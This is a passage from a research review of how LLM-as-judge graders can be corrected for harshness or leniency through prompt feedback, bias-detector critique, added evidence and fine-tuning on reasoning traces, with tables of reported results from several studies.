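| Rubric rewriting | 58% lower | 12% higher | 25% lower |

The optimized prompts had partly adapted to a particular mix of scores. When the mix changed, GEPA's advantage disappeared and the rewritten criteria did worse than the original ones. Offsets can also make scores less accurate on a batch with a different share of good work. Revising the prompt whenever recent errors were large lowered the overall error with rubric rewriting from 0.53 to 0.47.

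Mean absolute error ignores direction, so these results don't show whether the judges were too harsh or too lenient at first, or whether the new prompts changed that. The study also didn't measure whether the judges found the same problems as people did.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) come closer to correcting how a judge reasons, though they use a stronger model in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, both graded short stories. Opus then read ten of the stories with both graders' written reasoning and wrote a rubric for Qwen3-8B.

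Ye and Benton tested the rubrics by training a story-writing model on the smaller grader's scores. Training on Opus's own scores gave the largest improvement. Training on the smaller grader's scores achieved up to 35% of that improvement with the new rubrics, compared with 8% with the original grading prompt. But in a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 graded research plans, new rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Ye and Benton compared the graders by correlation, which stays the same if one grader's scores are all lower by a fixed amount, and they didn't measure whether the graders detected individual errors.

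### A second model that objects

A second model can give feedback on one verdict at a time, instead of changing the instructions for all future work. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents such a system and calls the second model a Reasoning-based Bias Detector.

The judge first chooses the best of two or more answers. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's choice, then writes an analysis and decides whether the choice was biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and chooses again. The detector doesn't read the judge's reasoning, so it criticizes the choice and has to guess what led to it.

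The researchers trained the detector on about 1,670 analyses by a larger model, keeping only those that reached the right conclusion about whether the judge was biased. They left the judges unchanged. The training covered four biases: preferring longer answers, preferring an answer because of its position, following a claimed majority opinion, and preferring a cheerful tone.

For GPT-4o, they compared the detector's full analysis with its yes-or-no conclusion alone. The figures show how often the judge chose correctly or, for position, how often it chose correctly in both orders.

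| Bias | No feedback | Conclusion only | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% |
| Position | 54.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% |
| Majority opinion | 51.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |
| Tone | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.2% |

The written reasons clearly mattered here, unlike the details in LUCID's message, possibly because they contain information about the particular case. The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a bare correct answer next to a long wrong one. An analysis comparing the two answers could reveal which one is right, and the judge could then improve without becoming less biased.

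The large gain on length also depends heavily on the test. Averaged over eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by 37 points on the researchers' own length test. On two existing benchmarks, the same detector added only 1 to 2 points for both length and majority opinion. A 14-billion-parameter detector added 5 to 11 points.

Some judges also kept their choice after the detector flagged it as biased. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that did this most often. Smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely to be wrong when they did.

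The judges chose between answers without rating the severity of errors, so the study can't show whether they became more or less harsh. A judge could choose the right answer more often and still exaggerate the faults in both. The study also didn't measure whether the judges detected individual errors.

### Self-reflection without human labels

Having the judge reconsider its own verdicts without help would take fewer resources, but there is reason to doubt that this can correct a severity offset. Reconsidering might reveal that the judge misread a sentence or broke a rule in the rubric. When the rubric allows a repeated phrase to be either minor or major, though, the judge's own reasoning doesn't show which label people would choose.

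Yang and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. They told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid the specific biases, and compared this with feedback from the detector:

| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid bias | Feedback from the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| Position | 53.4% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Majority opinion | 65.6% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Tone | 86.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

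A warning about bias made almost no difference, but it isn't quite self-reflection, since the judge didn't first give a verdict and then review it. The detector also had the advantage of training on cases with known answers, including some of the same kinds as those in the test.

In LUCID, GPT-5-mini became more lenient when told it was too strict. This helped where the claim was true but did harm on the balanced web sample, where it was false. The judge apparently couldn't distinguish the two cases. A judge's own assessment that it had been too harsh could presumably do the same harm, and nobody would notice without expert labels.

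A direct comparison would need three groups of second-pass grades: one with no message, one in which the judge criticizes its own verdicts, and one with feedback based on human labels. None of these studies includes all three.

### Showing the judge an agent's reasoning

Feedback can fail if the judge lacks the evidence to grade the work properly. Showing the judge the reasoning behind the work might help. In November 2026, Ghafouri tested this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, using AI agents that look up patients' records and place medical orders.

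Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of agents' work and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged whether each record contained an error. Discrimination here is the share of faulty copies that a judge flagged minus the share of the correct originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores 0.

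| What the judge could read | False alarms | Discrimination, errors that left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, errors that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Plus the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Plus the data the record system returned | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The returned data made the judges much less strict on correct work and much better at finding errors. Adding the agent's reasoning hardly changed false alarms and didn't improve detection overall. For errors where the agent misreported a clinical value, discrimination fell by 0.18, to 0.45.

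The study doesn't explain this drop. Some of the planted errors also put the false value in the agent's reasoning, which may have made the value look well supported. In the restaurant recommendations, more detailed reasoning traces made judges reject more of the sound work, but here the judges became slightly more trusting in cases where they shouldn't have.

Ghafouri assigned each planted error a level of potential harm using fixed rules that clinicians hadn't reviewed. The judges reported whether they saw an error, how confident they were, which step they suspected and what type of error it was. The study measures strictness and detection, but the judges didn't rate severity.

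Contradictions between a judge's explanation and its verdict are a more promising target for feedback. Ghafouri read 40 cases in which a judge had called a faulty record safe. In nine of them, the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. It had detected the error but given it too little weight, which is the reverse of exaggerating a harmless one. A program could look for such contradictions and return the verdict to the judge without new human labels, but Ghafouri didn't test whether the judge would then change its verdict.

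## Training a judge on reasoning traces

Feedback in a judge's prompt has to be repeated every time the judge grades, while training builds the correction into the model. The most common method, supervised fine-tuning, shows a model many pieces of work, each with a reasoning trace and a rating, and makes the model more likely to produce that trace and rating itself. In this section, a reasoning trace is what a judge writes before it gives a rating, not a solution that it grades.

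### Human labels rewritten as a trace

Zhan and colleagues first tested four untrained reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, with Kocmi and Federmann's prompt. The models graded translations from about 20 systems for each of three language pairs in WMT's 2024 evaluation. They often marked errors in translations that human annotators had considered error-free. The researchers call this "overestimation" of errors, which makes the models' scores too low.

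When the reasoning models mark errors in a translation where people marked none, the difference is in detection, because there is no matching human-marked error whose severity could be compared. Some of these extra errors may be ones that another person would have marked too, since people disagree about which translations are error-free. When Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of human annotation on long passages from WMT's 2023 data, the F1 score for identifying error-free passages was only 0.10.

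To correct the models, Zhan and colleagues used a program to turn each set of human error labels from the 2023 data into a short trace. They call the method ThinMQM. Every trace opens with the same two sentences about analyzing the translation, then lists the critical, major and minor errors that people had marked, and ends by adding up the penalties. For the Vienna sentence, the trace would list the repetition and the omission as major errors and "partaje" as a minor one, for a score of −11.

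Such a trace doesn't explain why the repetition is major. It shows the judge which labels people chose and what order to work in, so it is closer to a completed grading form than to a record of someone's thinking. The researchers acknowledge that their traces may not capture the variety of ways people evaluate translations.

They fine-tuned three models on 11,960 of these traces, half for English–German and half for Chinese–English, and tested the models on the 2024 data. The combined score in the table averages each model's agreement with people on which translation systems are better and its agreement with them on which individual translations are better.

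| Judge | Combined, before | Combined, after | Systems, before | Systems, after | Translations, before | Translations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 68.3 | 72.2 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 64.9 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 85.8 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 61.1 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 51.5 | 55.9 |

These are substantial gains for a small amount of training data. The trained 7B model scored higher than the untrained DeepSeek-R1 (68.8), a model nearly a hundred times its size. The trained QwQ scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (71.0) and xCOMET (71.9), a specialized metric trained on a large collection of human MQM labels. The gains persisted over three repeated runs, and the untrained models still scored lower when their prompt was reworded.

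The trained judges also wrote about 35 times less reasoning. Grading 1,000 English–German translations with QwQ took 40 seconds instead of 12 minutes.

Training shortened the judges' reasoning traces and taught them human labels at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change helped, or whether long reasoning had made the judges harsh. Some evidence suggests that the extra reasoning was wasted. The untrained models mostly wrote about as much for easy translations as for hard ones, and in nearly half of the comparisons they agreed with people less well than similar models that don't reason first. A judge trained on the same labels with long traces would be a useful comparison.

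### What the agreement scores leave out

The researchers measured the judge's agreement with people on systems and on individual translations, but neither measure shows how harsh a judge is. For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which calculates two p-values for the claim that one system in a pair is better, one from the human scores and one from the judge's. Each pair scores 1 minus the difference between the p-values, so 0.02 and 0.22 give 0.80, and the final figure is the average over all pairs. For individual translations, they counted how often the judge and people agreed on which of two translations was better or that the two were tied. Two of the judge's scores counted as a tie if the gap between them was within a threshold, which was set to give the judge the best result.

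Both measures are based on ranking, so a judge would get the same result on them if it doubled every penalty or added 5 points to each one.

Zhan and colleagues tested different penalties by replacing the usual 25, 5 and 1 points for critical, major and minor errors with 3, 2 and 1. The Vienna sentence's penalty would fall from 11 to 5, yet the untrained QwQ's agreement with people changed by only 0.33 points on average. DeepSeek-R1's changed by 0.23 and the 8B model's by −0.73. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that their results don't depend on the choice of penalties. It also means that the results are weak evidence of whether a judge's severity labels match people's.

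Before training, the two smallest models scored exactly 42.9, 68.0 and 43.5 on individual translations in the three language pairs, whatever prompt they received. Under the tie rule, a judge whose scores contain no useful information does best by treating every pair of translations as a tie, which matches people whenever they also saw no difference. The three scores are probably the shares of translation pairs that people had tied. If so, these models were useless for comparing individual translations before training. The 7B model still scored 68.0 on English–Spanish after training.

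Charts of the scores are the best evidence that the training reduced harshness. QwQ's scores were closer to the human distribution after training, especially for translations without errors. The researchers consider this the main reason its agreement with people improved. But they don't report the average difference between QwQ's scores and people's, and two distributions can match even when the individual scores don't. For example, the charts would look the same if people considered translations A and B error-free and the judge considered C and D error-free instead. Agreement on individual translations also improved, so such mismatches are unlikely to explain the whole change.

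Zhan and colleagues didn't separately test whether the judge still found the right errors. A judge can stop marking errors in clean translations because it has become better at recognizing clean translations, or because it marks fewer errors everywhere. Telling these apart would require the precision and recall of the marked errors before and after training, along with severity labels on the matched errors. The researchers say consistently identifying specific types of error may need more targeted training.

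Minor errors accounted for the largest share of the remaining differences between the trained QwQ and people, and mistranslation was the most common type among them. Minor errors are usually more common than major ones, which could explain part of this. The breakdown doesn't separate minor errors that the judge missed from ones that it added or labelled major.

### Guessing how people reached their ratings

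ThinMQM needs detailed human labels, which it writes out as reasoning traces. Most datasets record only a rating, such as 2 out of 5, not how the person chose it. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model to fill in the missing steps.

The researchers gave the model an item and the original rating instructions, and it wrote 16 reasoning traces, each ending in a rating. They kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one. For example, if people rated a story 2 for engagement, the kept trace might praise its vivid imagery, criticize its confusing jumps between scenes, and end with a 2. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these traces, separately for each of eight rating tasks.

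The table shows the averages and the results for three of the tasks, using traces from DeepSeek-R1. Better judges have a higher Kendall's tau (the rank correlation) and a lower mean squared error.

| Task | Tau, before | Tau, after | Squared error, before | Squared error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality | 0.171 | 0.260 | 2.78 | 2.49 |
| Engagement of short stories | 0.275 | 0.048 | 1.94 | 1.36 |
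| Consistency of news summaries | 0.141 | 0.276 | 2.90 | 3.48 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.281 | 2.19 | 1.75 |

Traces from a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave almost the same average correlation, 0.280. Training a Llama-based judge raised its average from 0.151 to 0.216.

Training had mixed results on two tasks. For story engagement, it brought the judge's ratings closer to people's but worsened its ranking of the stories, which was little better than random. This could happen if the judge learned to give most stories a rating near the average. For the consistency of news summaries, training improved the judge's ranking but moved its ratings further from people's.

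The researchers don't report whether the judge rated higher or lower than people, before or after training. The squared error sets only a limit:

mean squared error = offset² + variance of the differences

For translation, the offset could have been anywhere from −1.67 to +1.67 points before training and from −1.58 to +1.58 after. The third reported measure is a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in average rating, so it can't be used to determine the offset either.

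The traces seem to matter. When the researchers trained the same model on ratings alone, the average correlation was 0.191, slightly lower than without training, and the squared error rose to 2.35. This is better evidence for the value of traces than ThinMQM provides, since Zhan and colleagues made no such comparison. But the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the traces, because the ratings-only model seems to have learned from all the tasks together, while the other judges each learned one. That model also had to give a rating immediately, although it was built to reason first.

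The filter may also remove the examples that would most help correct a harsh judge. Suppose people gave an essay a 5, but the model that writes the traces gives it a 3 in all 16 attempts. No trace matches the human rating, so the filter drops the essay. The training data then includes only work on which the model could already match the human rating. Zhang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when the ratings of models and people are far apart, which is when a severity correction would be most useful.

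They also showed the model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have reached it. This avoids the gap, because every item can get an explanation. They tested this method only for writing better rating instructions. Across three tasks, it worked about as well as the original method on one, had mixed results on another, and did somewhat worse on stories.

Results from the same project suggest caution about training small judges, because four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, did better without training. They averaged a correlation of 0.316 using the original instructions, compared with 0.281 for the trained 8B judge. Rewriting the instructions based on the traces raised the larger models' average to 0.361.

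### Learning from its own judgments

A judge can also generate its own training examples, as long as there is some way of knowing which of its judgments are right. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, did this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images. The judge's task was to choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture. Each round had three steps:

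1. The model created pairs of answers in which one was probably better. For descriptions, it took one of its own answers and changed a detail or two, for example turning downtown skyscrapers into suburban houses. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times, and the researchers paired the most common answer with a different one.
2. The judge compared the answers in each pair and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept a judgment only if the judge had chosen the expected answer with the pair in both orders.
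3. They fine-tuned the judge on the reasoning and choices that they had kept, then used the improved judge in the next round.

Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such choices, rose from 38% to 54%, despite a drop from 52% to 49% in the third round. On a second benchmark, it rose only from 50% to 54%. The share of training examples that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%, so the judge had more data to learn from in later rounds.

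Planting errors in descriptions is a better way to train a judge to detect errors than to rate their severity. When a program changes "red bus" to "blue bus", nobody has to label the error by hand, but the change doesn't show how much people would mind it. In the Chinese image descriptions, people rated colour errors as worse than age errors, while GPT-4o rated them about the same. Planting errors would not have revealed that difference. Lin and colleagues' judge chose between answers without rating errors, so their results don't show whether it became harsher or more lenient.

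A different kind of self-training does seem to have affected severity. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) studied models that mark errors in translations. The untrained model marked 1.02 major errors for every minor one, while people marked 0.58. In one example, a translation rendered "straightforward" too literally. People marked two minor errors, but the model marked the whole passage as one major error, which carries a penalty of 5 instead of 2 under the usual weights. After self-training without human labels, the model marked separate minor errors in that example, as people had.

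A judge could move closer to human severity without seeing any human labels by training on the consensus of its own outputs. The method finds that consensus with minimum Bayes risk, which generally means producing several outputs and choosing the one that agrees best with the rest. If a judge labels a phrase major in three attempts out of ten and minor in the other seven, training on the consensus removes the occasional harsh label. But if it labels the phrase major nine times out of ten, the consensus is harsh too, and training would reinforce it. This method can therefore correct harshness that comes from inconsistency, but probably not a strict standard that the judge applies every time.

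The ratios also cover all the errors each side marked, not just matched ones. As the example shows, merging two minor errors into one major error changes both the count and the severity.

### A loss that takes distance into account

Standard fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For ratings, this means the loss ignores how far a wrong rating is from the right one. If the right rating is 4, a judge that leans towards 3 can have the same loss as one that leans towards 1.

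Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add a term for the distance between the judge's rating and the right one:

loss = λ × (judge's average rating − reference rating)² − log(probability of the trace and the reference rating)

The judge's average rating is the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. λ controls how much distance matters, and the researchers usually set it to 1. The table compares three judges when the reference rating is 4. The second-to-last column shows the rating's contribution to the cross-entropy loss, using natural logarithms.

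| Probabilities | Average rating | Squared distance | Cross-entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on 4, 50% on 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 50% on 4, 50% on 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.94 |
| 50% on 4, 25% on 3, 25% on 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Cross-entropy alone can't distinguish the three judges. The second judge is much too harsh, and the squared distance gives it by far the largest loss. The third judge's two mistakes cancel out in the average, so only the cross-entropy penalizes them.

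In principle, this loss is well suited to correcting an offset. If a judge rates everything a point too low, the squared distance is 1 on every item, and training can reduce it by raising every rating. Standard training can also do this, but it gives no extra weight to the largest mistakes.

TRACT trains a judge in two stages, because a judge that learns from another model's traces can come to depend on them. In the first stage, the model learned from GPT-4's traces and ratings. Its typical error was then 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's traces for the training items, but 0.63 when it wrote its own traces, as it would when grading new work.

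In the second stage, they had this model write a trace for every training item and replaced its ratings with the original ones. They then went back to the untrained model and trained it on the new traces. The typical error was now 0.45 with either the training traces or freshly written ones.

The table shows the average correlation with the reference ratings on four test sets, for judges based on Mistral 7B.

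| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard loss, no traces | 0.488 |
| Standard loss, GPT-4's traces | 0.557 |
| Squared distance, no traces | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | 0.556 |
| TRACT, both stages | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement comes from the squared-distance loss. Without any traces, it raised the correlation by 0.135, and the full method with traces added only another 0.027. With GPT-4's traces alone, the loss didn't help. A Llama-based judge showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.642 for squared distance without traces and 0.675 for TRACT. Anyone who mainly wants ratings could therefore get much of the benefit without training on traces, though the judge would give no reasons.

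Chiang and colleagues report only correlations for the four test sets, and the typical size of the rating errors on the training items doesn't show whether the ratings were too high or too low. The loss should reduce the offset, but these results don't show whether it did. The test also didn't involve lists of errors, so it can't show whether training affects detection.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

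Several of these methods keep a trace if its final verdict is right. Lin and colleagues found a trace that passed this filter despite poor reasoning. Two answers transcribed a long number from an image, and one contained an extra digit. The judge chose the correct answer for describing the font and colour of the text, and never mentioned the extra digit. Training on this trace would have taught the judge to reward description instead of accuracy.

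On two groups of questions, training pairs based on the model's most common answer produced better judges than pairs based on the known correct answer. The researchers suspect that unsound reasoning explains this result. Having more training data explained only part of the difference, but unsound reasoning is a doubtful explanation for the rest, because both methods filtered by verdict and so could both let it through. There is some evidence that the reasoning improved overall. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, reviewers preferred the later rounds' reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier rounds' in 10%.

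Passing the filter in *Through the Judge's Eyes* is poor evidence that a model weighed the work as a person had, because the model had 16 attempts to match the human rating. On a five-level scale, a model that chose ratings at random would match at least once for 97% of items (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The models that wrote the traces were surely better than random, and training on their traces did help.

Filtering by total score has the same problem when a judge lists errors. Suppose people marked one major error in a translation, for a penalty of 5. A trace that misses this error but lists five harmless phrases as minor errors also totals 5, so the offset would be zero and the filter would keep the trace. Training on it would teach the judge to overlook a serious error and mark things that aren't errors.

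TRACT's second stage doesn't filter traces, so a trace could support a 3 but end with the original rating of 5. Training on such traces would teach the judge to give ratings that don't follow from its reasoning. These mismatches may be rare. GPT-4 rated the quality of 200 second-stage judgments, with the original ratings attached, at 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.78 for judgments with GPT-4's own traces. However, GPT-4 may have rated too generously, particularly when the traces came from a model trained to imitate it.

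One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), the judge receives a reward during training only when both are right. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores a rationale on whether it supports the verdict, whether its claims are sound and whether it covers the main points. In one example, two rationales supported the same correct answer. One identified a conversion error in the rejected answer, while the other treated the wrong figure as correct and relied largely on presentation. Both scored almost perfectly on supporting the verdict, and only the scores for soundness and coverage separated them.

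Checking whether a judge's reasoning about severity is sound would require knowing which consequences of an error matter to people. Annotators rarely write this down, so someone would probably have to collect short explanations along with the labels.

### Learning another judge's standards

Labels from a strong model are much cheaper than labels from people, but they can pass on the model's severity. The arithmetic is simple:

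student's offset from people = student's offset from teacher + teacher's offset from people

In PatientAgentBench, the two judges rated clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did. A smaller judge that reproduced the two judges' ratings exactly would have the same gap, so training it to match them more closely would not bring its ratings closer to those of clinicians.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges in this way. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned from its reasoning traces and ratings. The students then practised further with a reward that depends on distance:

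reward = 1 − (student's rating − teacher's rating)² ÷ 81

If the teacher gives a 7, a student that gives a 5 gets a reward of 0.95 and one that gives a 2 gets 0.69. A rating in the wrong format gets −1. Since a two-point difference lowers the reward so little, the format penalty may have mattered more. Liu and colleagues report that this stage mainly reduced the share of badly formatted answers, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

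Training clearly improved the students' agreement with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose not to compare the students with people because they wanted to study how judges behave as trainers of other models and needed a fixed standard. Their results therefore aren't evidence that the students grade as people do.

In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model learns to predict the ratings that GPT-5.4 will give its answers. Its "calibration" is how closely the predictions match those ratings, and on one benchmark it rose from 0.70 to 0.75. Because this measures agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than with people, a model could score perfectly and still share all of GPT-5.4's harshness or leniency.

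None of these studies measured how much of a teacher's offset passes to the student. A simple test would be to have people, the teacher and the student rate the same work, then compare their average ratings.

One possible fix is to measure the teacher's offset on an anchor set and correct its ratings before training the student. This should work if the student trains only on ratings. If it also trains on traces, a trace that lists serious flaws and concludes with a 2 would now end with a 3, and the student would learn from reasoning that doesn't fit the rating. The traces would then need to be regenerated to match the corrected ratings, for example by showing the teacher each corrected rating and asking for an explanation, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues did with human ratings.
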